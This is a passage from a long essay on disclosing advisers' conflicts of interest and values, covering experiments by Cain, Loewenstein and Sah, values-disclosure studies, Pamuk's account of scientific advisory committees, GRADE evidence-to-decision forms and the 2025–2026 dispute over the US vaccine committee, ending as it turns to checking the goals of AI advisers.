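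A recipient should respond differently to disclosed interests and disclosed values. If her adviser earns a commission, she should suspect that the advice favours the product, and allow for that or ask someone who earns nothing from the sale. Every recommendation needs a value judgement, so having one isn't a fault in the advice. She should ask whether she agrees with the judgement and, if she doesn't, what the advice would have been under her own values.

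Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Some philosophers want scientists to be just as open about their values. Researchers have tested both kinds of openness, and neither helps recipients as much as its supporters hope.

### Coins in a jar

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment on disclosing interests, and Cain's doctoral thesis of the same title gives the full results. The researchers divided 147 students into advisers and estimators, and the estimators had to guess the value of the coins in six jars. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggested value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. They earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents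 of the true value, less for a worse guess, and nothing if they were more than $5 out.

Some advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and their estimators knew this. The others earned more when the guess was too high, with a maximum of $5.50 when it was more than $5 over. About half of the estimators with these advisers saw a note in large bold type, just below the suggestion, explaining how the adviser was paid. All the advisers also earned a bonus for an accurate private estimate, so comparing that estimate with their suggestion shows how far the suggestion departed from what they thought.

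| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

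Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested values $4 higher when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount what they say, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) later studied both mechanisms, which they call strategic exaggeration and moral licensing.

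Estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough. When advisers gained from accuracy, estimators guessed an average of $2.27 below the suggestion. When they knew about a conflict, they guessed $6.02 below it. But advisers with disclosed conflicts made suggestions $7.68 higher than advisers who gained from accuracy, so the extra $3.75 discount corrected for only about half of the difference.

Cain acknowledges a weakness in the experiment. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the average guess after disclosure was almost exactly that. This was luck, because people tended to underestimate the jars and the exaggerated advice happened to cancel that out. Individual guesses were nevertheless further from the truth, because they were more scattered. But an estimator who sensibly discounted the advice could end up further from the right answer. The fall in earnings also narrowly missed the usual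 standard of statistical significance.

A follow-up by the same team avoided these problems. The researchers asked 261 people to advise on or estimate the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each estimator kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers who had to disclose a conflict wrote it out by hand. Advisers with a conflict suggested an average of about $236,000 without disclosure and $255,000 with it, though their private estimates averaged about $203,000 either way. Estimators took about $11,000 off the advice without disclosure and $26,000 off with it. The extra discount of about $14,000 was too small to offset the $19,000 rise in the advice. Estimators' earnings fell from $1.37 to $0.87 per house, and this time the difference was statistically significant.

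### Why people discount too little

Cain's estimators knew only that their advisers wanted a high guess, whereas the council in the flood example knew its engineer's exact bias. The estimators would have struggled to correct the advice even if they had known the average exaggeration, because advisers varied so much. Those who disclosed a conflict suggested $7.10 more than their private estimates on average, with a standard deviation of $6.35. An estimator who subtracted $7.10 would often have missed the adviser's private estimate by several dollars.

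People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million. They first asked whether the answer was above or below a suggested figure, such as 422 million or 141 million. Some students read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others read that the person wanted them to answer too low. Students who saw high figures gave higher answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

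Cain doesn't conclude that disclosure is generally harmful. He expects it to help people who know from experience how much to discount advice, such as institutional investors. Patients and first-time house buyers rarely have that experience.

### Trusting the advice less but following it more

Even someone who discounts advice correctly may find it awkward to refuse it. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports an experiment with 120 pairs of strangers in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair advised the other, the chooser, on whether to roll die A or die B for a prize. Die A had better prizes, and 98 percent of people in a pilot study preferred it. But most advisers would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked die B. The chooser could see all the prizes and decided in front of the adviser.

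When advisers disclosed their conflict of interest, 76 percent of choosers picked die B, compared with 42 percent when advisers did not. Among choosers advised to pick B, those who received a disclosure trusted the advice less and were less pleased with their choice. On a five-point scale, agreement that the adviser had put the chooser's interests first fell from 3.35 to 2.86 with disclosure, while discomfort about refusing the advice rose from 2.57 to 3.14.

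The disclosure "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but it can sound like a request for a favour. Sah and colleagues call the resulting pressure to comply the panhandler effect. The choosers followed a recommendation they didn't trust. Even when the top prize was a $50 voucher, disclosure raised the share choosing die B from 30 to 75 percent.

People may also comply because they worry that refusing would suggest they think the adviser is biased. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) finds this worry whether the conflict of interest is big or small, and whether the disclosure is voluntary or required by law. In one of the team's experiments, a man on a ferry offered passengers either $5 for completing a survey or a lottery ticket worth less than that on average. When he made no recommendation, 8 percent chose the lottery, and 20 percent did when he recommended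 it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42 percent did, although they trusted him less.

The pressure to comply is weaker when the disclosure comes from someone other than the adviser. In another die-roll experiment, choosers learned of the conflict of interest either from the adviser or from a note in their instructions. Among those advised to pick die B, 84 percent complied when they learned of it from the adviser and 52 percent when they read it in the note, with no significant difference in trust. Deciding in private and having a chance to reconsider also reduced the pressure. When choosers could change their minds after the adviser had left, compliance fell from 88 to 50 percent.

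These were small favours to strangers, and most choosers could see for themselves that die A was better. A patient deciding about surgery has much more to lose by following advice out of politeness, but is also less able to judge it.

### When disclosure raises trust or changes nothing

Disclosing a bias can also make an adviser seem more expert. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel studied more than 250 recorded consultations in which surgeons told men they had early prostate cancer. Some surgeons volunteered that surgeons are biased towards surgery. Six months later, 71 percent of their patients had chosen surgery, compared with 26 percent of the other surgeons' patients. Surgeons who disclose this bias may also recommend surgery more strongly, so the researchers tested the effect of the disclosure itself in an experiment in which about 450 men watched an actor playing a surgeon. Of the men who heard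 the disclosure, 74 percent chose surgery, compared with 65 percent of those who didn't. The men who heard it also trusted the surgeon's expertise more.

Other disclosures have little effect on recipients. In an experiment at the Cleveland Clinic with just over 1,900 patients, some received a letter before their appointment saying that their doctor had financial ties to industry worth at least $20,000. Because the letter came from the hospital before the appointment, patients felt little social pressure and had time to think. Afterwards, 57 percent of recipients knew about the ties. But recipients trusted their doctors about as much as other patients did and were no more likely to miss appointments. They may have thought that their own doctor was an exception, or that finding another one was too much trouble. They also couldn't tell from the letter whether any particular prescription would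 have been different without the money.

Disclosure can also put people off good advisers. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) reports six experiments in which people were keener to change advisers after a disclosure, even when the advice was good and they had enough information to see that.

Disclosure might still help if it makes advisers avoid conflicts of interest. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of American laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public, and the results are mixed. Doctors in Massachusetts prescribed fewer branded antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins after a disclosure law, but also fewer generic ones, so it's unclear whether patients got better treatment. A federal law had little effect on average payments but concentrated them among fewer doctors. In states that published payments, the amounts fell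 for doctors who had been accepting less than $100 and rose for those who had been accepting more.

### Scientists who state their values

In *Values in environmental research*, Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested how people judge scientists who disclose their values. They recruited 494 Americans online and showed each a slide from a fictional scientist, Dr Riley Spence, who studies bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics. On the slide, Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. On some slides, Spence also said that economic growth, or public health, should be a top national priority. Participants then rated Spence's competence, honesty, trustworthiness and other qualities on a scale from 1 to 7.

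Compared with saying nothing about values, stating a preference for economic growth lowered Spence's average rating by 0.75 points, and stating one for public health lowered it by 0.31. Concluding that BPA was harmful had a larger effect, raising the rating by 1.05. Elliott and colleagues also grouped participants by the participants' own priorities and by the conclusion they had read. Averaged across these groups, stating a value lowered the rating by about 0.74 points when the conclusion suited that value and by 0.29 when it went against it. This reaction is sensible, because a scientist who favours growth but finds a chemical harmful probably hasn't distorted the evidence to support that preference. But the groups were small and the pattern was uneven, so it is only suggestive.

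Hicks and Lobato (2022), in *Values disclosures and trust in science*, repeated the experiment with 988 Americans and a more thoroughly tested rating scale. Stating a value lowered the rating by 0.12 points (95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 0.28 to a gain of 0.04), compared with 0.52 points in the same analysis of the original data. The replication therefore makes a large drop unlikely, at least for this chemical, but a small one remains possible.

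That average combines opposite effects for the two values. A scientist who put public health first scored about 0.65 points higher than one who put economic growth first. The two groups were the same size, so an average loss of 0.12 means that stating a concern for public health raised the rating by roughly 0.2 and stating a concern for growth lowered it by roughly 0.4. In both studies, people thought worse of a scientist who favoured growth.

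Hicks and Lobato also found no evidence that people trust a scientist more for sharing their values. A simple comparison misleadingly suggests such an effect, because most participants favoured public health. Suppose 80 out of 100 people do, and everyone rates a public-health scientist 5.2 and a growth scientist 4.6, whatever their own values. If each scientist is shown to half of each group, 40 of the 50 people who share their scientist's values rate the public-health scientist, compared with 10 of the 50 who don't. The average rating is then 5.08 in the first group and 4.72 in the second, even though shared values affected nobody's rating. After adjusting for this, Hicks and Lobato estimated the effect of shared values at 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.16 to 0.36.

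Their sample had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and BPA is much less politically divisive than climate change. Hicks and Lobato suggest that the pandemic may also have made people more used to scientists talking about public health. Both studies also measured only what people thought of the scientist, not whether they could use the disclosed value to reinterpret the finding.

### Whether scientists should keep quiet

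The philosopher Stephen John thinks openness can do harm. His *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic duty to be open, transparent, sincere or honest. Most people can't judge individual scientists, so they rely on scientific institutions having good standards. But many also believe, wrongly, that good science is free of values. If they learn that values influenced a finding, they may conclude that the scientists did something wrong and reject a claim they had good reason to believe. John would instead require scientists to avoid "wishful speaking", roughly meaning letting what they want people to believe decide what they say.

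Defenders of openness reply that this argument shows openness can lower trust, but not that the lower trust is justified. If people distrust science because they misunderstand it, scientists should explain how it works. John answers that this may take too long when a problem is as urgent as climate change. But hiding values leaves the misunderstanding in place, and people who later discover those values will have a better reason for distrust, because scientists concealed them. During the pandemic, many people could see that advice to isolate put health ahead of income and schooling, whether or not scientists said so.

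The more careful defenders of disclosure accept that scientists can disclose only the values they know they are using, and that listing every judgement in a study would bury the important ones. Scientists should therefore mention the judgements that could change a recipient's decision, and rely where possible on widely shared values.

Moore (2018) replies to John in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust* by citing a 1961 survey suggesting that 90 percent of doctors who diagnosed cancer would choose not to tell the patient. Their reasons included unsubstantiated fears about the effects on patients. Experts who decide when the public can't handle the truth may be similarly mistaken, and they are unlikely to find out if they never disclose it. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position, which he calls epistemic paternalism.

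John's argument is stronger for factual claims than for recommendations. Someone can have good reason to believe a well-supported forecast without knowing how the forecasters weighed the risks of error. But if an adviser hides the values behind a recommendation, the person receiving it will find it harder to judge whether it fits her own values, even if she is more willing to follow it.

Douglas (2023) argues in *The importance of values for science* that if scientists state their values, people can find experts who share their own and who would judge the evidence as they themselves would with the same training. Douglas cites Hicks and Lobato in support, but their results suggest that people don't automatically use disclosures in this way. Schroeder also points out that few people have time to look for a like-minded expert on every question.

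### Which disclosures let a recipient correct the advice

To correct for an adviser's bias, a recipient needs to know its direction and size. Most financial disclosures reveal only the direction. A patient who hears that her doctor receives a fee for enrolling people in a trial can't tell how much the fee affected the recommendation, and may feel more pressure to agree. She would do better to ask a doctor who receives no fee, so that she can compare the two opinions. Cain and colleagues found in the last of their 2011 studies that people discount biased advice better when they see unbiased advice beside it.

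A financial disclosure is more useful if it lets the recipient work out when the conflict of interest matters. A home seller who knows the agent's commission can estimate which offers the agent would want the seller to accept too soon, and judge those more carefully.

Disclosures of values can be just as vague. A doctor who says "I'm cautious about cancer" tells the patient which way he leans but not how far. In the biopsy example, the doctor could instead state his 10 percent threshold and the patient's 15 percent risk. The patient, whose own threshold is 20 percent, could then correct the advice without guessing the doctor's motives.

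| What the adviser discloses | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|
| A fee for enrolling patients in a trial | Ask someone who receives no fee |
| A commission of 1.5 percent of the sale price | Work out which offers to judge for herself |
| A general priority, such as public health | Ask how it affected the advice |
| A treatment threshold and the patient's own risk | Apply her own threshold |
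| Results under two different value judgements | Use the result that fits her values |

The last two kinds of disclosure are the most useful, but they depend on the expert reporting figures honestly. A patient is better protected if the estimate of his risk comes from a published calculator that he can check.

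## Designing advisory bodies whose goals can be checked

A doctor can tell a patient how high a risk must be before she would advise treatment. A committee can do this only if its members agree on a figure, and many committees are told to leave values out of their advice. Pamuk (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, argues that advisers who follow such instructions become less useful, while those who ignore them lose the neutrality their authority depends on.

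### Pamuk's paradox

Pamuk calls advisers neutral if they refrain from moral and political judgements, and useful if they help a government set its goals and reach them. She thinks a committee can have more of one quality only by giving up some of the other.

Advisers have to make value judgements even in tasks that look technical. They must decide how much evidence is enough and what is important enough to include in a summary. If they describe only how acid rain has changed a lake's chemistry, a minister won't know whether the change is bad, but if they call it "damage", they have already judged that it is.

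The philosopher Gregor Betz suggests that advisers can avoid most value judgements by hedging each claim until it is beyond reasonable doubt. Pamuk replies that this, like Stephen John's high standard of evidence, would withhold information people need. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a £10 million water filter would prevent an outbreak costing £1 billion. A report limited to well-supported claims might omit the filter, though its expected benefit is £50 million, five times its cost.

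Pamuk interprets some parents' refusal of vaccines the same way. They may accept that a severe reaction is very unlikely but think it would be so terrible that even a tiny chance of it is too much. She says refusing may be rational for an individual parent, because the benefits of vaccination go to the population, though it shows little concern for others. That is plausible for a disease the child will probably never be exposed to, but much less so during an outbreak, when the vaccinated child gets a large share of the benefit.

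Advisers who hide their value judgements can make the public less willing to accept their later advice. In February and March 2020, senior American health officials told the public that masks were not effective. The evidence was uncertain, and the officials had to weigh the risk of more infections against the risk of leaving health workers short of masks. They mentioned neither the uncertainty nor the trade-off. When they began recommending masks in April, many people didn't accept the new message.

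An older case also involved an unstated judgement. Early in 1976, swine flu broke out at an army base in New Jersey and one soldier died. ACIP, the American vaccine committee, advised producing a vaccine but not yet giving it to anyone. The CDC's director then polled the members by telephone on whether they would oppose vaccinating everyone within three months, and they all went along with it. About 40 million people had the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine turned out to be associated with a higher risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. Stockpiling the vaccine would have postponed the question of whether a needless campaign would be worse than a late one, but the members settled it by telephone without having to write down an answer.

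Pamuk doubts that a committee can solve this problem internally. She thinks it should disclose its judgements and give outsiders what they need to examine and criticise them.

### A goal set by elected politicians

Elected politicians can choose the goal and let experts choose the means. Britain sets its interest rates this way. The government gives the Bank of England a target of 2 percent annual inflation in consumer prices, and a committee of nine chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet the target. Anyone can look up both the target and the actual inflation rate. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the Bank's governor must write an open letter explaining why and what the committee is doing about it.

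But the target doesn't determine how fast inflation should return to 2 percent after a shock, such as a jump in energy prices. Suppose inflation has reached 6 percent and the committee can choose between two plans.

| | Inflation over the next three years | Extra unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Raise interest rates sharply | 3%, 2%, 2% | 2 percentage points for one year |
| Raise interest rates gently | 5%, 3%, 2% | 1 percentage point for one year |

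Both plans bring inflation back to 2 percent. Over the three years, the sharp rise avoids three percentage points of inflation (two in the first year and one in the second) but adds one point of unemployment for a year. Anyone who chooses it is therefore treating a point of unemployment for a year as no more than three times as bad as a point of inflation for a year. A worker who fears losing her job and a pensioner with savings may weigh the two differently, and the 2 percent target doesn't specify how to weigh them.

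In its remit, the government acknowledges this trade-off and asks the committee to explain how quickly it means to return inflation to the target, but it lets the members decide how much weight to give unemployment. The Bank publishes each member's vote, which helps outsiders a little in judging those weights. If two members expected the same results from each plan but voted differently, they would have to be weighing unemployment differently. But members often disagree about the forecast too, so outsiders can't be sure which disagreement explains the vote.

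Most advisory bodies have much vaguer goals than a central bank. Flanigan (2025), in *Political Ideology and Public Health*, points out that even a mandate to promote everyone's health isn't neutral, because it puts health ahead of things like fun, tradition, religious observance and freedom. Such a mandate also doesn't specify how much of these a committee may sacrifice for a given gain in health. Flanigan also argues that the American public health profession shares a progressive ideology that gives too little weight to autonomy. She admits that this is a sweeping generalisation. It is also weak evidence about a particular committee, whose members may be more varied than their profession or may set their politics aside.

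When politicians don't make the goal clear, advisers may guess what it is. According to Pamuk, SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group, didn't seriously consider a lockdown in the early weeks of the pandemic, partly because its members thought extreme measures would be politically unacceptable. Ministers who relied on this advice may not have realised that the scientists had made a political judgement for them. A remit could reduce this risk by requiring advisers to describe the effects of measures they expect to be unpopular, and to list any they have ruled out for political reasons.

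### A form for stating the panel's values

Another way to reveal a panel's values is to make the panel answer a fixed list of questions. The best-known list in medicine is the evidence-to-decision framework from GRADE, an international group that develops methods for writing guidelines. The World Health Organization uses it, and ACIP has its own version. Nearly all the questions require a value judgement, though only some mention values explicitly.

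| Row | What the panel must decide | Where a goal enters |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Whether the advice is for individual patients or a population | Whose benefits and costs count |
| Priority | Whether the problem is serious enough to act on | How it compares with other problems |
| Desirable and undesirable effects | Whether each is trivial, small, moderate or large | Which outcomes to include, and how much each matters |
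| Certainty of evidence | How sure the panel is about the effects | Which outcomes are critical to the decision |
| Values | Whether people differ in how much they value the main outcomes | Whose preferences the panel considers |
| Balance of effects | Whether the effects favour the treatment | The implied trade-off between benefits and harms |
| Resources and cost-effectiveness | Whether the benefits justify the cost | What else the money could achieve |
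| Equity | What would happen to health inequities | Which inequities matter |
| Acceptability | Whether the people affected would accept it | Whose objections count |
| Feasibility | Whether it can be done | How much effort it is worth |

The answer in the row on certainty can depend on values, even though that row looks the most purely scientific. Under GRADE's rules, a panel's overall certainty is normally the lowest of its certainty ratings for the *critical* outcomes. Suppose a panel has strong evidence that a drug prevents heart attacks and very weak evidence about a rare form of liver damage. Its overall certainty is very low if the members classify liver damage as critical, and may be high if they classify it as important but not critical. A reader who sees only the final grade could mistake a disagreement about the importance of liver damage for one about the quality of the studies.

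The row on values concerns the preferences of the people the advice is for. Panels sometimes fill it in from their own impressions, so a recipient should check whether the panel cites research on what those people want. If it cites none, the answer may be the members' guess.

At the end of the form, the panel decides whether its recommendation is strong or conditional. Under GRADE, a strong recommendation should mean that nearly all well-informed people in the patient's position would choose the treatment, and a conditional one that most would but many would not. In the made-up example of ten patients with atrial fibrillation, nine would accept a blood thinner that caused one extra bleed for every three strokes prevented, so a panel might recommend it strongly. Only four would accept one that caused 12 extra bleeds for every three strokes prevented, so the panel should make at most a conditional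 recommendation, probably against the drug. Someone who receives conditional advice therefore knows to ask how it fits her own priorities.

The form's main weakness is that panels don't have to explain how they combined the rows. Two panels could describe the benefits as moderate, the harms as small and the effect on equity as uncertain, and still make opposite recommendations. Members can also choose a recommendation first and then fill in the rows to support it. Both problems would be easier to spot if panels had to state the smallest benefit that would still have led them to the same recommendation. Readers could then compare that threshold with their own.

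### Options instead of a single recommendation

A panel can also decline to recommend a policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, aims to be relevant to policy but never to prescribe it. Such a panel can still be very useful if it shows which option suits which goal.

Suppose ministers ask how to deal with a winter virus in schools, and the panel makes these estimates:

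| Policy | Hospital admissions | Pupil-days of school lost |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 400 | 0 |
| Test pupils regularly | 200 | 1 million |
| Close schools for a time | 100 | 3 million |

Compared with doing nothing, testing prevents 200 admissions but loses a million pupil-days, or 5,000 for each admission prevented. Compared with testing, closing schools prevents another 100 admissions but loses another 2 million pupil-days, or 20,000 for each. The panel can therefore report that testing is best for anyone who would give up between 5,000 and 20,000 pupil-days to prevent one admission. Doing nothing is best for anyone who would give up fewer, and closing schools is best for anyone who would give up more. Ministers then have to choose a trade-off, and parents can ask them to defend it.

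The panel still influences the decision through its choice of options. If it leaves out testing, the minister can only do nothing or close schools, which prevents 300 admissions but loses 3 million pupil-days, or 10,000 per admission. A minister who would give up 8,000 pupil-days to prevent an admission will do nothing, and one who would give up 15,000 will close the schools, though testing would have suited both of them better. The panel's choice of outcomes matters just as much, since leaving out parents' lost earnings, for example, would understate the harm of closing schools.

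Some recipients also need a single answer. An insurer has to know whether to pay for a vaccine, and a frightened patient may not want a table of thresholds. Under Pamuk's own proposal, a committee would give them a single recommendation, and members who disagreed would publish written dissents, as US Supreme Court justices do. The political theorist Alfred Moore had suggested publishing committees' votes, but Pamuk thinks votes alone reveal too little about why members disagreed and how sound their reasons were. A member who has argued against a recommendation in private is also well placed to tell outsiders which of its assumptions are doubtful.

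Pamuk didn't find any official committee that published written dissents during the pandemic. The closest thing was Independent SAGE, a group of British scientists who formed a rival to the official advisory group. They published all their advice, streamed some of their meetings on YouTube and gave opposition parties arguments to use against the government. Pamuk credits them with making the official group more open. But a rival group also needs checking, because it chooses its own members, who may agree with each other even more than the official advisers do.

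Politicians might pick whichever opinion suits them, and Pamuk accepts that this is hard to rule out without evidence of how politicians behave. A dissent would at least make it easier to see what they had picked. A minister who follows a dissent that puts schooling ahead of hospital admissions has in effect accepted that priority, and voters can hold the minister to it. This works less well if the dissenter has the facts wrong, because few voters could tell.

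### Agreement between advisers with different values

People receiving advice may not need to know any adviser's exact goal if advisers with very different goals recommend the same thing. Yglesias (2025), in *The crisis of expertise is about values*, suggests that when a group of experts has diverse values, outsiders can find the real expertise by looking at what its members agree on. He says, for example, that many heating engineers are sceptical of electric heat pumps because of a mix of professional knowledge, self-interest and politics. If one of these sceptics recommends a heat pump for your house, that is better evidence than the same advice from a climate campaigner.

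In an invented example, two advisers assess 200 proposed measures, of which 100 would serve the recipient and 100 would not. One adviser tends to favour such measures and endorses 95 of the good ones and 60 of the bad ones. The other tends to oppose them and endorses only 50 of the good ones and 5 of the bad ones.

The first adviser endorses 155 measures, of which 95 are good, so if the recipient hears only that this adviser endorses a measure, the chance that it serves her is 61 percent. The opponent endorses 55, of which 50 are good, so if she hears only the opponent's endorsement, the chance is 91 percent. If their judgements are independent, an average of 47.5 good measures and 3 bad ones receive both endorsements, so a measure that both advisers endorse has a 94 percent chance of serving her.

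Most of the assurance therefore comes from the opponent, and the supporter's agreement adds only three percentage points. Five independent supporters would all have to endorse the measure to provide as much evidence as one opponent. But five people with the same training and outlook are unlikely to be independent. If they always gave the same answer, all five would provide no more evidence than one of them, and the chance would still be 61 percent. A long list of like-minded organisations supporting a recommendation may therefore be much weaker evidence than it looks.

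The trouble is that advisers with different values often disagree.

| Supporter | Opponent | How often this happens | Chance that the measure serves the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses | Endorses | 25% | 94% |
| Endorses | Rejects | 52% | 45% |
| Rejects | Endorses | 2% | 56% |
| Rejects | Rejects | 20% | 6% |

More than half the time, the supporter says yes and the opponent says no, which leaves the recipient of their advice close to the 50 percent she started with. She then has to use the remit, the form or the range of options to find out why they disagree.

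The opponent must also be competent. Someone who rejects every measure never provides reassurance, and someone who endorses 5 percent of good measures and 5 percent of bad ones provides no information about which are good. A minister who appoints people only for their opposition will get a panel that looks diverse but whose endorsements don't help anyone judge a measure.

Deciding which differences a panel should include is also hard. The political theorist Mark Brown argues that advisory committees should represent a range of social perspectives. Pamuk objects that nobody knows which perspectives are relevant to a new technology until someone has worked out its effects, which is the committee's job. A small group of highly educated people also can't represent a whole country, however carefully its members are chosen. But agreement among the members of an unrepresentative panel is still informative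 if some of them would have been quick to object to advice that neglected what the recipient cares about.

### The American vaccine committee since June 2025

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and began appointing replacements. He said the old committee was full of conflicts of interest and that replacing every member would restore public confidence.

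The new members soon changed the committee's advice. In September they voted against giving the combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox to children under four, and put off a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December they voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. Parents would instead decide with a doctor if the mother had tested negative for the virus. The committee also downgraded its advice on COVID-19 vaccines.

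The CDC made the biggest change itself, without a vote by the committee. In January 2026 it cut the number of vaccines recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March a federal judge, Brian Murphy, blocked the January cuts, set aside the new committee's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving. Murphy found that the appointments broke a law requiring federal advisory committees to be balanced, and he called the appointees "distinctly unqualified" (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*).

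Other bodies had begun to issue their own advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics publishes a childhood schedule that still includes hepatitis B vaccine at birth. The Infectious Diseases Society of America (IDSA) and other professional societies have published guidance for their own fields. Several western and northeastern states have formed alliances to coordinate their recommendations. CIDRAP runs the Vaccine Integrity Project, which reviews the evidence and publishes its search methods so that others can check them. CIDRAP therefore has a rival project when it reports on Kennedy.

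### What each side says it wants

Both sides describe their goals in much the same terms. In June 2026 Kennedy's department rewrote ACIP's charter, and a spokeswoman said the changes would improve "transparency, accountability, and efficiency" and preserve the committee's mission of reviewing evidence and recommending vaccines. Critics told CIDRAP that the new charter loosened the requirement for expertise and shifted attention away from vaccines. The American Public Health Association, one of the groups suing, describes the case as a fight to "defend vaccine science". IDSA wants a return to an evidence-based process with qualified members.

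A parent can't tell from this how either side would weigh a rare side effect against a rare infection. APHA's mission statement, which Flanigan quotes, is more informative because it names improving the public's health and achieving equity as goals.

The new committee's votes are better evidence of its goals than its supporters' statements. It let parents decide about hepatitis B vaccination, which suggests that its members wanted to give families more choice. But its vote on the combined vaccine took a choice away. Before September, the CDC already preferred two separate injections for a young child's first dose, because the combined one causes about one extra fever-related seizure in every 2,300 to 2,600 children, but parents who wanted fewer injections could still ask for it. A commitment to parental choice therefore explains only the first vote, whereas a strong aversion to harm caused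 by vaccines would explain both. Two votes are limited evidence, though, and members may also have had unusual beliefs about how common the harms are.

A completed evidence-to-decision form could have helped to separate these explanations. If the members thought the birth dose was more dangerous than earlier committees had believed, they would have had to enter this under undesirable effects, where other scientists could check it. If they accepted the usual estimates but gave more weight to parents' wishes, that would have appeared under values or acceptability. Kevin Ault, a former ACIP member and a critic of the new committee, told CIDRAP that it had considered only one of the dozens of studies of the birth dose and didn't seem able to evaluate evidence in an organised way. If he is right, having the form did little good because nothing compelled the members to use it properly.

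The hepatitis B vote also resembles offering options instead of a recommendation. To benefit, parents would need to know how often a mother's test misses an infection, how often babies catch the virus from someone else, and how often the vaccine causes harm. Without those figures, "decide with your doctor" mostly leaves the question to parents and their doctors. That advice also isn't neutral, because some parents will take the loss of a universal recommendation as a sign that the vaccine doesn't matter much.

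Replacing the whole committee at once made it harder to learn anything from agreement among its members. The old members may well have been too alike in their values, as Flanigan's account of the profession suggests. Adding a few competent sceptics would have made the committee's endorsements more convincing. Filling every seat with people Kennedy chose risked replacing one like-minded group with another, and the court found that most of the new members also lacked the necessary expertise.

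The two sides still agree on the 11 vaccines that the January schedule kept for all children, including those against measles, polio and whooping cough. An endorsement from officials so willing to cut the schedule counts for more than one from another medical society, as the opponent's endorsement did in the worked example. It would count for less if they kept these vaccines only because dropping them would have been unpopular. The two sides disagree about the rest, so a parent has to look at the evidence and the goals behind each recommendation.

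### Where matters stand in December 2026

ACIP hasn't met since the March ruling. The government did not appeal the parts of the ruling that blocked the January schedule and set aside the committee's votes. It appealed only the ban on the 13 appointees, arguing that the ban leaves the committee without enough members to act. At the hearing on 6 October, one of the three appeal judges said Murphy hadn't explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees. As far as is publicly known, the appeal court had not ruled by early December.

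Meanwhile, the backlog of vaccine decisions is growing. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported in September that regulators had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but that the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stalled. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) lists other open questions, such as whether to give babies an extra early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called the societies' work "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". Their advice can't fully replace ACIP's, because ACIP also determines which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children.

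With the expert committee unable to meet, politicians have started making vaccine decisions themselves. In August President Trump signed an executive order calling for children to receive their injections at separate visits, as Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported. This nearly reverses the arrangement at the Bank of England, because an elected politician has chosen the means. Spacing out injections might reassure some parents, but it also means more appointments to miss. Without a stated goal, nobody can judge whether the order is working.

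Later that month Kennedy gave the public 30 days to comment on whether to change how the government classifies vaccines (Dunleavy, 2026, *After Trump order, RFK Jr. seeks input on US pediatric vaccine recommendations*). Comments can raise points officials have missed, but they come from people who feel strongly enough to write, so they are a poor measure of what most parents want.

Kennedy's department is accepting nominations for new ACIP members until 31 December, and IDSA is encouraging qualified people to apply. Candidates could explain in writing what evidence would persuade them to recommend, or not recommend, hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. If the department published the answers, parents could see before the first vote whether the new members differed from each other and whether any shared the parents' priorities.

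## Checking the goals of AI advisers

Advice from AI systems is worth checking because nearly half of people's conversations with AI assistants are requests for information or practical guidance, according to research cited in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). A minister can ask the members of a panel how they voted and why. An AI system has no members and keeps no minutes, but anyone can ask it the same question a thousand times, far more often than a doctor or committee would accept.

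Here, an AI system's goal means whatever its advice tends to bring about, so a recipient can look for that goal without deciding whether the system wants anything.

### Whose goals can shape the advice

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which laptop to buy. At least four goals could influence the answer.

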